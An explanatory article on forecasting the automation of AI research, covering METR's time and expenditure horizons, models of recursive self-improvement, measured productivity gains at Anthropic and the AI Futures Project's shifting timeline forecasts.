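METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. METR estimated from interviews with two leading contributors that each further 1% reduction takes about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. An agent that had spent $2,500 and gained exactly 1% would therefore be at its horizon. METR started several models from a record set in March 2026 and gave them about $10,000 for each run.

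The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 gained about 1% and 1.5%, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. The highest expenditure horizon was about $3,300, compared with about $250,000 worth of human effort on the contest so far. At $150 an hour, $3,300 pays for 22 hours of work, close to the time horizons of that spring. The comparison is loose, because most of the agents' spending went on running experiments, but it suggests that the hours on METR's main chart were not wildly inflated for this kind of problem.

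The expenditure horizon doesn't yet give a date, because one contest isn't enough to establish a trend. It also measures agents working alone, while researchers mostly use them as assistants, and METR did not test the newest models of that summer. It is useful for forecasting because it has a natural end point. If agents became the better buy at every budget, the curves would never cross, and METR notes that if this held across the work of a leading AI company, AI research would count as automated under many definitions. In a follow-up note on measures of ability, METR (2026) suggests switching at that point to the ratio of what a person and an agent each spend to reach the same result, which remains meaningful after agents have overtaken people.

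METR also set out to raise the upper limit of the original measure. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published new evidence in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* on how well public models do AI research work, and warned that this was getting harder to measure. The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Progress was still exponential on tasks that a program can check, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by *MIT Technology Review*. Models did worse on tasks that call for judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at marking philosophical arguments.

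The failure at designing tests is the more serious of the two for someone extrapolating the chart, because choosing what to measure is part of AI research. An agent could pass the 167-hour mark, about a month of work, on software tasks with checkable results and still need a person to decide which tasks are worth doing.

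## Is AI already speeding up AI research?

Predicting a date from METR's time horizons requires assuming that the doubling time stays constant. If AI speeds up the research that improves AI, the doubling time shrinks, and a date based on the past trend will be too late. At a steady four months per doubling, time horizons would take about 41 months to grow from their spring 2026 level to a year of work at 80% reliability. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, they would take about 26.

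AI's help makes research progress faster than its past trend only if that help is growing. If AI had made researchers 30% faster throughout the past five years, the past trend would already include that boost. Forecasters therefore need to know whether AI's contribution to research is rising, and whether each increase causes another.

### The feedback loop

People use the term "recursive self-improvement" for anything from a helpful coding tool to a system that builds its own successor. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, study something more exact. They ask when AI progress would keep getting faster even if the number of researchers and chips stayed fixed, which they call a self-sustaining acceleration. The loop they describe has four steps:

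1. Researchers find better algorithms, so it takes less compute to train a model of a given ability. Between 2019 and 2026, the training needed to match GPT-2's loss fell by a factor of about 700.
2. With the same chips, better algorithms produce a more capable model.
3. The more capable model does more of the research, or helps people do more.
4. The extra research finds further improvements to the algorithms.

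Diminishing returns work against this loop. In industries from farming to chipmaking, steady progress has required more and more research effort, because people find the easy ideas first. Even if AI research were fully automated, progress could slow down if the difficulty of finding new ideas grew faster than the AI's ability to find them.

In the basic version of the model, the loop sustains itself if:

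return to research × research effort per unit of capability × capability per unit of algorithmic efficiency > 1

Each of the three terms is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that results from a 1% change in another. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the return to research by dividing the growth of algorithmic efficiency by the growth of research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so they set the return at 1. For the last term, they find that a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency adds about 0.065 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

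Nobody has measured the middle term well. For the loop to sustain itself, those 0.065 points have to raise research effort by 1%, or about 15% per full point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

As a rough check, Cunningham and colleagues compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. They assume AI gave researchers no clear benefit at that point. By April 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, since 1.09^16 is about 4. At that rate, a 1% gain in algorithms leads to a further gain of about 0.6%, then 0.35%, with later gains shrinking toward zero.

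Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would put the loop further below the threshold. But 9% is an average over a period in which each point seems to have become more valuable, so the latest models could be worth more than 9%.

The result is also sensitive to the estimate of algorithmic progress. Their paper lists another estimate, in which efficiency across the whole training process improves tenfold a year rather than threefold. Using that estimate roughly doubles the return to research and lowers the threshold to around 7% per point, which the 9% figure would exceed. But research effort may now be growing much faster than they assume, which would raise the threshold. The calculation is therefore more useful for showing what to measure than for deciding whether a self-sustaining acceleration has begun.

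A rise in the pace of progress wouldn't settle the question either. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), which models a similar loop, finds that progress can be fast without amplifying itself, and that a loop can start to amplify itself before anyone sees progress accelerate. It also finds that companies that share improvements could form a self-amplifying system together even if none of them would alone.

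### What a compute shortage does

AI researchers test ideas by training models, which requires chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only about 10% of its 2024 research compute for the final training of its products and the rest for experiments. If AI lets a team design ten times as many experiments but the company can't run any more than before, most of the new designs have to wait. In the model, this limit weakens the link between capability and research effort, so a loop that sustained itself for a while could stop doing so.

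How much it weakens depends on whether more thought can make up for fewer experiments. Better researchers might choose experiments more carefully or learn more from small ones. One attempt to measure this from changes in the relative prices of staff and chips was inconclusive.

A shortage of chips for training would be a separate problem. Much past algorithmic progress has helped large models more than small ones. In an extreme case, a better algorithm would have no effect until a company had enough compute to use it, so even a brilliant automated researcher would soon run out of improvements that worked on the existing chips. But Cunningham and colleagues note that researchers may have found algorithms that favor large models because they expected more compute every year. With a fixed supply of chips, they might have looked for different ones.

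More capable AI can also earn companies more money to spend on chips, which creates a slower feedback loop. By Todd's count, the revenue of the leading AI companies other than Google grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at about eightfold a year in early 2026. Companies still have to build data centres and find power for them. Local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

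Progress may also speed up in only some areas. AI is likely to help most with tasks whose results a program can check, such as making existing code run faster. Some of these gains are limited. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think temporary spurts are likely, and they think self-sustaining acceleration is more likely in checkable skills than across all work.

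### Timing programmers with and without AI

The most direct way to measure how much AI helps is to let people use it for some tasks and not for others. METR did this in early 2025 with 16 experienced developers who worked on large open-source projects. According to Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast*, the developers listed 246 real tasks that would each take an hour or two, and estimated the time for each. METR then randomly decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. Because the developers made their estimates before they knew which tasks allowed AI, METR could use the estimates to adjust for difficulty.

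The developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI, but they thought it had made them 20% more productive.

The trial showed that experienced people can misjudge even the direction of AI's effect on their work. It is much weaker evidence about whether AI is speeding up AI research in late 2026. METR's *June-August 2025 progress report* (2025) called the result a snapshot of early-2025 tools in one setting, where developers knew their projects very well and had less to gain from help.

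METR started a second trial to see how the effect was changing, but couldn't complete it as planned. Bowley (2026) reports in *METR's developer productivity research* that many developers had come to rely on AI so much that they refused to work without it, while others took part but withheld certain tasks. People online reported the result as an 18% productivity boost, but Bowley points out that METR never claimed this.

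This kind of selection probably makes AI look less useful than it is. Suppose a developer has equally long tasks, and AI halves the time she needs for half of them and saves nothing on the rest. AI then saves her a quarter of her time. But if she leaves the tasks where AI helps out of the trial, because she might have to do them without AI, the trial finds no saving. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) judged that newer models were speeding developers up, but METR no longer had a reliable figure for how much.

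Surveys don't require anyone to work without AI, but they rely on people's own estimates of how much AI helps them, which were wrong in the first trial. In a survey of 349 technical workers summarised in METR's *Featured Research*, the median worker said AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR doubts the effect is that large.

### From faster coding to faster research

Even a reliable estimate of how much AI speeds up coding would not measure how much it speeds up AI progress. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI made engineering at a leading company 1.6 times as fast but overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. The overall speedup is smaller because engineering is only part of the staff's work, algorithmic progress needs chips as well as staff, and AI progress also comes from buying more compute and data.

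Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Thomas Kwa, lead author of METR's original time-horizon paper, argues that this implies each researcher's output more than doubled, assuming the new code is as good and as concise as the old (Kwa 2026). If other work strictly limited research, staff would have little use for the extra code, so their continuing to write it suggests that it had some value.

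Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree. One reader of Kwa's note replied that his team now tests more product ideas but finds good ones about as often as before. Easier coding also encourages people to write programs they wouldn't have bothered with before. These add to the total but may be worth little, so the eightfold figure is a poor basis for a forecast without other evidence.

### METR's review of Anthropic

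Until late 2026, almost all the evidence about AI's effect on research inside leading companies came from the companies themselves, and some of it was weak. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report based its assessment of the risks of automated research mainly on a survey of 16 staff, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR (2026) found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion and overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration before full automation.

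From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR took a much closer look at how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic provided benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of algorithmic efficiency and training compute, staff numbers, spending on AI agents and internal surveys, according to METR's list of what it saw, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR also held about 15 interviews.

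METR published its findings on 5 November. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had been improving on the AECI, the company's own version of the ECI, at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). In one year, Anthropic had made about as much progress as in the previous two.

METR judged from this and from unpublished evidence that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It said it would not be surprised if the true speedup was closer to 1.3x or 3x. This range is wider than the confidence interval because it also reflects doubt about whether the index measures the right thing.

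METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Its guess, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), was that AI accounted for about 80% of it. If the pace has gone from 1 to 2 and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.2. AI therefore multiplies the pace by 2 / 1.2, or about 1.7. (Counting in doublings instead gives 2^0.8, which is also about 1.7.)

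The 80% applies to October 2026, and METR thought other causes had played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic had attributed the identifiable gains behind Claude Mythos Preview to human research. The cause matters for forecasting because a few good ideas from people could raise the pace for a year and then run out, whereas help from AI may grow as the models improve.

METR saw no sign that limits on algorithms, data, training compute or experiment compute would stop further progress over the next 12 months. Of the report's findings, this one is the most relevant to the compute shortages in Cunningham and colleagues' model. But METR said it wasn't confident in the finding, and it had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times as it received more information.

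The result contradicted what several well-informed people had expected. According to *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of METR's report, diminishing returns and the need for ever more compute make a large acceleration hard to achieve unless some other input to research grows a great deal. Mowshowitz notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

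### Twelve times as productive, but only twice as fast

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that this was double the gain they had claimed with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because staff put little effort into their answers and individual productivity gains are not the same as company-wide gains.

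Still, a twelvefold gain for individuals is compatible with a twofold gain for the company. Suppose a project takes 100 hours, and AI makes 55 of those hours go 12 times faster but doesn't help with the rest. The 55 hours shrink to about 4.6, and the other 45 stay as they are. The project now takes just under 50 hours, so it goes about twice as fast:

1 / (0.45 + 0.55 / 12) ≈ 2.0

The 55% is an invented figure, but the calculation shows that further acceleration would depend more on AI helping with a larger share of the work than on it speeding up the parts it already helps with. If AI did those 55 hours of work instantly, the project would still take 45 hours and go only 2.2 times as fast as without AI. If AI instead gave the same twelvefold help with 80 of the 100 hours, the project would go 3.75 times as fast.

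In interviews, staff similarly told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people, though METR saw some signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part.

### How far outsiders can check the result

Anthropic had the right to remove anything non-public from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still say when its conclusions depended on removed material. Its researchers also found that they could interpret much of this evidence in several ways, and they did not all agree on the overall picture. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement more than METR thinks ideal.

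Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who co-wrote the 2020 scaling-law paper, defended the redactions, saying that details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster (KSL, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*). This is a reasonable concern, but the same details would show whether the cause was likely to last. METR's independence helps a little here, since it takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it access to their models.

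The published AECI figure also depends on three unreleased models that Anthropic finished training between July and October 2026 and that outsiders can't test. Mowshowitz points out that with public models alone, one could still argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at the old rate. The unreleased models make that reading hard to defend, but only Anthropic and METR have seen how they perform.

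The index favours tasks that a program or another model can grade. Chan and Huamani report METR's concern that the acceleration might not extend to "messy" tasks (*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*). METR already had reason to worry about such gaps from a March 2026 study, summarised in its *Notes*, in which people who maintain software projects would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed a benchmark's automatic tests.

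METR suspects that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make a return to a normal pace look like an acceleration. If a normal pace is 25% higher than the one METR used, the 1.9 falls to about 1.5, leaving less acceleration to attribute to AI. The 1.9 could also be too low. METR noted that certain growth rates had risen further in recent months, and that the AECI had at times understated how much models' real-world effects were growing.

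Even so, a return to the old pace is not the most likely explanation, because the whole confidence interval is above 1 and METR had seen far more than it could publish. But the evidence that Anthropic has sped up is stronger than the evidence for the 80% figure, which outsiders can't check. The evidence is weaker still for the industry as a whole, because METR studied only one company.

### The companies' own figures

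Anthropic's estimates had been rising towards METR's. In August 2026 the company said that AI was making its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the speed had doubled, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). In a second report, also published on 5 November, METR reviewed Anthropic's August claims and concluded that they had understated the acceleration overall. According to Mowshowitz, the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a document that Anthropic publishes with each model, gave a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, which doesn't contradict METR's figure. The card for Haiku 5.5 then gave 1.7 times, and METR said its own figure was higher because it included newer models.

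| Measure | Result | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| METR's trial, early 2025 | 19% longer with AI | Time that 16 experienced developers took on their own tasks |
| METR's survey, early 2026 | 1.4 to 2 times | Technical workers' estimates of the value of their work |
| Mythos Preview system card, April 2026 | About 4 times | Anthropic staff's estimates of their own productivity |
| Anthropic's merged code, spring 2026 | 8 times | Amount of code per day |
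| Opus 5.5 system card, September 2026 | At least 1.5 times | Speed-up at Anthropic |
| METR's review, November 2026 | 1.9 times | Growth of Anthropic's index scores, including unreleased models |
| Slack polls, October 2026 | About 12 times | Anthropic staff's estimates of their own productivity |

The figures in the table differ mostly because people measured different things. Code volume and self-reported productivity give the largest figures, but they are the least direct measures of the pace of AI progress.

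In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that, by its automation index, Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made the ratings. Even if the ratings are right, the index does not measure speed. If Claude did that 26% of the work instantly and helped with nothing else, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. A twofold speed-up would also require help with the work that people lead.

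The index could be more useful as an early sign of wider automation. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and research is plausibly close to fully automated by the end of that year. But the extrapolation uses less than a year of data, and companies probably automate the easiest work first, so the last part of the work may take longer to automate than the first.

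OpenAI has published less that outsiders can compare. In July 2026 it said that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. The share must therefore have started below 1%. Cunningham and colleagues take the increase as a sign that AI has become much more valuable for research. But it measures what OpenAI puts into research, and the company could be spending more on agents without getting proportionate results. OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher by March 2028.

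One reason for caution about those results is Ramez Naam's finding that agents at OpenAI improved more slowly on real research than predicted. Naam and METR could both be right, since METR measured scores at Anthropic, while Naam's evidence is mostly about tasks at OpenAI. An acceleration limited to well-specified tasks would produce both fast-rising scores and slow gains in everyday research.

Anthropic may also have reached a threshold in its own safety policy, which *AI hallucinating misleading information*, a post on the August risk report, quotes as "a doubling over pre-AI-assisted rates of progress". Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, thinks Anthropic has already passed it. METR's central estimate of the total increase is about twofold, but the part due to AI is about 1.7-fold, so whether Anthropic has passed the threshold could depend on which figure the policy refers to. McCandlish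 wrote on 5 November that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He promised Anthropic's own analysis "in the coming weeks", including where the company stands against the policy, in the same statement, which is printed in full in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

### What a faster pace does to a date

If the new pace held steady, a milestone four years away at the pace of March 2024 to October 2025 would be two years away on METR's central estimate, with a range of 16 months to just over three years. But a forecaster who halved the four-month doubling time for METR's horizons to two months because of METR's report would count part of the speed-up twice. The four-month figure comes from models released in 2025 and early 2026, so it already includes some of the speed-up since October 2025. The forecasters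 who brought their dates forward after the report needed a further reason to expect the pace to keep rising.

For the 100-hour project to go from twice as fast to four times as fast, AI would have to help with about 82 of the hours instead of 55, assuming it still made that work twelve times faster. The added hours would probably include choosing which experiments to run and interpreting the results. McCandlish summarizes METR's findings as showing that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

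## Why did the most detailed forecasts move later in 2025 and earlier in 2026?

The AI Futures Project publishes the equations behind its forecasts and revises its dates every few months, so outsiders can see what changed each time. In 2025, its best-known forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, pushed back their dates for the automation of AI research. In 2026, they moved those dates earlier than where they had started. The largest changes in both directions came from their estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research before it can do all of that research itself.

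### The forecast behind AI 2027

Kokotajlo had a good record when the group published *AI 2027*, its scenario of the near future, in April 2025. In 2021 he had described how he expected AI to develop up to 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* considers the result a basically reasonable history of the following four years, apart from errors such as putting American limits on chip exports in 2024 instead of 2022. (The blog's writer helped to write *AI 2027*, so he isn't a neutral judge.)

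In the scenario, AI agents improve gradually in 2025 and 2026. In 2027 they become good enough at programming to speed up AI research substantially. AI passes human level around the middle of that year, and superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, follows by early 2028. AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) describes the website as a branching story with numerical forecasts in the appendices. A story needs specific events, and Lifland says in the interview that any single prediction, such as one about an AI's exact goals, was unlikely to come true.

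The main numerical forecast was for a "superhuman coder", a milestone slightly harder to reach than the Automated Coder. It extrapolated the growth in the length of tasks AI can complete, but allowed for a doubling time that had already fallen to about four months and could keep shrinking. It also allowed for AI speeding up research before the milestone, and for extra time because of the gap between benchmarks and real work. The model's output was December 2028. Lifland's own median was 2030 because he expected problems the model left out.

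Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was in the early 2030s, so neither thought AGI was more likely than not to arrive by the end of 2027. In the discussion *It looks like AI 2027 was posted on April 3rd, 2025?*, one of the scenario's authors explains that the story was faster than their medians but close to most of their modes (the single years they considered most likely), which were around 2027 or 2028.

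A reader replied that writing a scenario by repeatedly asking what is most likely to happen next makes the whole sequence too fast. Suppose AGI requires four steps, each with a 60% chance of taking six months and a 40% chance of taking two years. A writer who picks the likelier outcome every time gets a story that lasts two years. But the chance that all four steps go quickly is only 13% (0.6⁴), and the median total time is five years.

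### Curves that reach infinity

The most disputed part of the forecast was the shrinking doubling time. If each doubling takes less time than the one before by a fixed fraction, infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period:

time until the horizon is infinite = current doubling time / fraction by which each doubling shortens

If the current doubling time is four months and each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the time horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. If each doubling takes 5% less time, this happens after 80 months. The result doesn't depend on whether AI can do ten-minute tasks or ten-hour tasks today. A forecast based on such a curve therefore depends heavily on the percentage, which is hard to estimate because a few years of noisy data fit a range of percentages about equally well.

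The argument continued after the group published its next model, when a physicist called these curves "unphysical" in a discussion on the AI Futures Project's blog. He pointed out that a software engineer might do about ten years of actual programming in a career, so an AI that reliably completes ten-year tasks is already superhuman. Its horizon could then grow to 100 or 1,000 years without ever being infinite. He thought an ordinary exponential with a lower target would serve the same purpose.

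Kokotajlo agreed that exponentials are more common in general, but answered with a simple model of why this trend should be different. An AI starts a task with a head start over a person, who then improves the result faster and eventually overtakes it. The horizon is the time at which the person catches up:

horizon = AI's head start / (person's rate of improvement − AI's rate of improvement)

Suppose the AI starts 10 points ahead and the person adds 5 points an hour. If the AI adds 4 points an hour, the person catches up after 10 hours. At 4.5 points it takes 20 hours, and at 4.9 points it takes 100. If the AI improves as fast as the person, the person never catches up, even though the AI is a finite system. The physicist objected that real performance flattens out with time, for people as well as for AI. Kokotajlo accepted this but said that versions of the model with flattening curves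 gave the same qualitative result.

His model is a good reason to take infinite horizons seriously, but it doesn't predict when they will occur, because nothing in it determines when the two rates will meet. He also told the physicist that it was reasonable to assume a steady exponential with a lower target, and that users could select this option in the group's newer model.

The choice matters a lot when the target is high. Lifland estimated that an Automated Coder would need a horizon of 125 years, while Kokotajlo estimated three years. On a steady exponential, those estimates are 5.4 doublings apart, or almost two years at four months per doubling.

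### GPT-5 and the longer forecasts of 2025

In spring 2025 Kokotajlo said he would wait until the summer to see whether progress on time horizons was accelerating, and would shorten his timelines if it was. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August. Many people had expected a leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and took the smaller improvement as a sign that progress was slowing.

In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research roughly halved his probability that AI research would be fully automated within three years. One reason was that OpenAI probably hadn't built GPT-5 on a much better pretrained model, which suggested that the company saw little return from more pretraining compared with more reinforcement learning.

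He also extrapolated METR's time horizons. With a doubling time of 170 days, AI would complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability in about four years. He thought AI research might start to speed up substantially around then. But he had little confidence in a four-year extrapolation, because growth in compute would probably slow towards the end of it and horizons might start to grow faster than exponentially.

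Four years at 170 days per doubling is 8.6 doublings, so Greenblatt started from an 80% horizon of about 26 minutes. If the doubling time were four months, the same 8.6 doublings would take 34 months, and the date would move from August 2029 to about June 2028. Much of the disagreement between forecasters in late 2025 and spring 2026 was over which of these doubling times to use.

GPT-5 was weaker evidence for longer timelines than its reception suggested. A commenter on *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* wrote that GPT-5, an iterative release, had lengthened many people's timelines. Another reader suggested that OpenAI may have wanted to match its competitors with the smallest model it could, in which case GPT-5 was better evidence of the company's costs than of what it could build. Greenblatt replied that his update "isn't mostly from GPT-5" and that the release had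 only prompted him to write up his changes for the year.

Some of the apparent slowdown came from METR's older set of tasks. In August 2025, forecasters were working with an estimate of about 2 hours 20 minutes for GPT-5's time horizon, which METR later revised to more than three and a half hours.

### The AI Futures Model

The group replaced its earlier forecast in December 2025 with the AI Futures Model, which simulates AI research in three stages.

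In the first stage, AI takes over programming. The model combines the work of human programmers and AI agents into one measure of coding labour, which rises as AI can do more kinds of coding task. To forecast when the Automated Coder will arrive, a user chooses the time horizon it would need. The model then estimates how much effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) would produce that horizon, and when a leading company will have that much compute.

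In the model's second stage, AI takes over research taste, which multiplies what a company learns from its experiments. Lifland originally estimated that the best human researchers learn 3.7 times as much from the same experiments as the median researcher. By that estimate, an AI that improved from median to top taste would make research almost four times as productive without any new chips.

In the third stage, better AI speeds up research, which in turn produces better AI. Depending on the parameters, progress from a Superhuman AI Researcher to superintelligence can happen within months, or it can slow down and take many years.

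The model's central dates were May 2031 for an Automated Coder and July 2034 for superintelligence. Its forecast for full automation of coding was about three years later than that of the model behind *AI 2027*, mainly because the group had lowered its estimate of how much AI would speed up research before that point. Most of this shift therefore came from a new model and a changed estimate, and comparatively little from disappointing results.

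*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) says its authors base their overall views on intuition as well as the model, although they guess that extrapolating trends has a better record than intuition alone. Kokotajlo wrote that the model conflicted with his sense of where things were heading, and that he had moved his forecast later because he thought his intuition was probably wrong. His median for an Automated Coder was now late 2029, and Lifland's was early 2032.

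Press reports of this change confused the milestones. 一色 (Isshiki) put AGI in 2031 in the headline of a column for a Japanese technology site, *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, but May 2031 was the date for an Automated Coder, which only has to take over the programming at an AI company. Isshiki also wrote that the forecast had moved by about four years, but this compares the year in the title of a story with the central date of a model. The two models differed by about three years. Isshiki attributed the delay to shortages of power, data centres and chips, which were not the group's main reason.

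The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’, expert warns in ‘doom timeline’* reported a delay of about three years "with 2034 its revised prediction for the development of superintelligence". The three-year delay applied to coding, while 2034 was the date for superintelligence, so readers could easily conclude that a three-year delay had moved the forecast from 2027 to 2034. The article also quoted Kokotajlo's new estimate of "around 2030" without saying which milestone it referred to.

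### Two updates in 2026

By April 2026 Kokotajlo had moved his median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland had moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives four reasons:

- The group switched to METR's revised measurement, Time Horizon 1.1.
- It added results for three new models, Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6.
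- Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5.
- Kokotajlo was so impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 that he lowered the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one.

The first two reasons and most of the third came from new data, while the fourth was a judgement about how to interpret the data. Their relative sizes can be roughly estimated by assuming steady exponential growth. Claude Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was about 70 minutes, and reaching three working years (6,000 hours) would take 12.3 doublings, or 68 months at 5.5 months each. Shortening the doubling time to four months removes about 19 months, and lowering the target to one year removes another six. The actual forecast moved less than this because the group already expected doublings to get faster. But the shorter doubling time probably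 did matter more than the lower target, since Lifland's date moved about as much as Kokotajlo's and the group lists the lower target only for Kokotajlo.

The group also mentioned evidence from outside the model. Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, was earning more than $2.5 billion a year nine months after its release. Some researchers at AI companies kept predicting, even in private, that AI research would soon be automated. The group gave these predictions only a little weight, because many other researchers expect it to take longer.

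The August update changed the model far more than the dates. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, called their reliance on time horizons a serious weakness, because nobody knew which horizon an Automated Coder would need. They added two other ways to set the date. The one they preferred uses coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes programmers. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so they assumed that the extra part, uplift minus 1, grows exponentially:

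doublings needed = log₂((uplift at the milestone − 1) / (uplift today − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2 in August, that the excess over 1 doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of about 20. The excess would therefore have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19), or about 4.2, doublings. That is 21 months, which gives May 2028. The milestone is easier to define in terms of uplift than time horizons, but current uplift is hard to measure. Kokotajlo's rough lower bound, from METR's incomplete second trial, was 1.04. Using that figure with his other two estimates would move the date to about spring 2030.

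The doubling time is also uncertain. The figure in Anthropic's staff surveys had risen from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which implies a doubling every two months. The group lengthened this to about 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview was above Anthropic's usual trend, and Kokotajlo lengthened it again in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt. Staff probably exaggerate, but that would explain the growth only if they exaggerated more over time.

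The other new method extrapolates revenue, which had risen tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Revenue is easy to observe, but the group still had to guess what a company's revenue would be when it reached the milestone. Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him nearly the same date. He had chosen the parameters himself, though, and the group acknowledged that they might have subconsciously favoured values that confirmed their existing views.

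They also corrected an assumption that had made the feedback loop too fast. The earlier version had left out the time a company needs to train a new model before it can benefit from a better algorithm. The forecasts moved slightly earlier, and the forecasters became slightly more confident in them. Brendan Halstead, who was publishing his own forecast for the first time, still thought the model was overconfident. His result from the model was a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030, which he lowered to 60%.

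### The update of November 2026

On 10 November, five days after METR published its report on Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed AI down by much. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had put even odds on reaching that milestone before 2029, and Lifland's median had been about 2030. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

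METR's report was the largest single cause. The group calculated from its figures that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the August model, a speed-up that large had less than a 4% chance of happening by November 2026. By this measure, progress was five months ahead of *AI 2027*, although in August the group had judged that it was slower than in the scenario.

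The authors used several methods to turn the new evidence into a date for a Superhuman AI Researcher:

- Extending the recent improvement in AI's research taste in a straight line gives July or September 2027, depending on how they handle uncertainty in the parameters. It assumes that progress gets no faster than it is now.
- Extending staff reports of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028. An exponential may be too cautious here, while the reports themselves may be too optimistic.
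- Extending Anthropic's figures for the share of research tasks at each level of automation gives late 2027.
- Extending the growth in how much each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index adds to research speed gives December 2027 if the staff reports are accurate. It gives July 2027 if AI was hardly automating any research a year earlier.
- A simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson gives some time in 2027, but only if better software can sustain the feedback loop by itself.
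- The AI Futures Model gives February 2027 when the authors keep only the simulations in which AI speeds up progress 1.7 times by November 2026. The date is later if they also require a speed-up of 1.2 times in May 2026, because the remaining simulations grow more slowly.

Most of these methods start from METR's estimate or Anthropic's own figures, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. If those numbers are too high, all the dates based on them are too early. At the low end of METR's range, the total speed-up would be 1.3 times and AI's contribution only about 1.24 times. Greenblatt had already expected roughly that for 2026, so there would be little reason to change a forecast like his.

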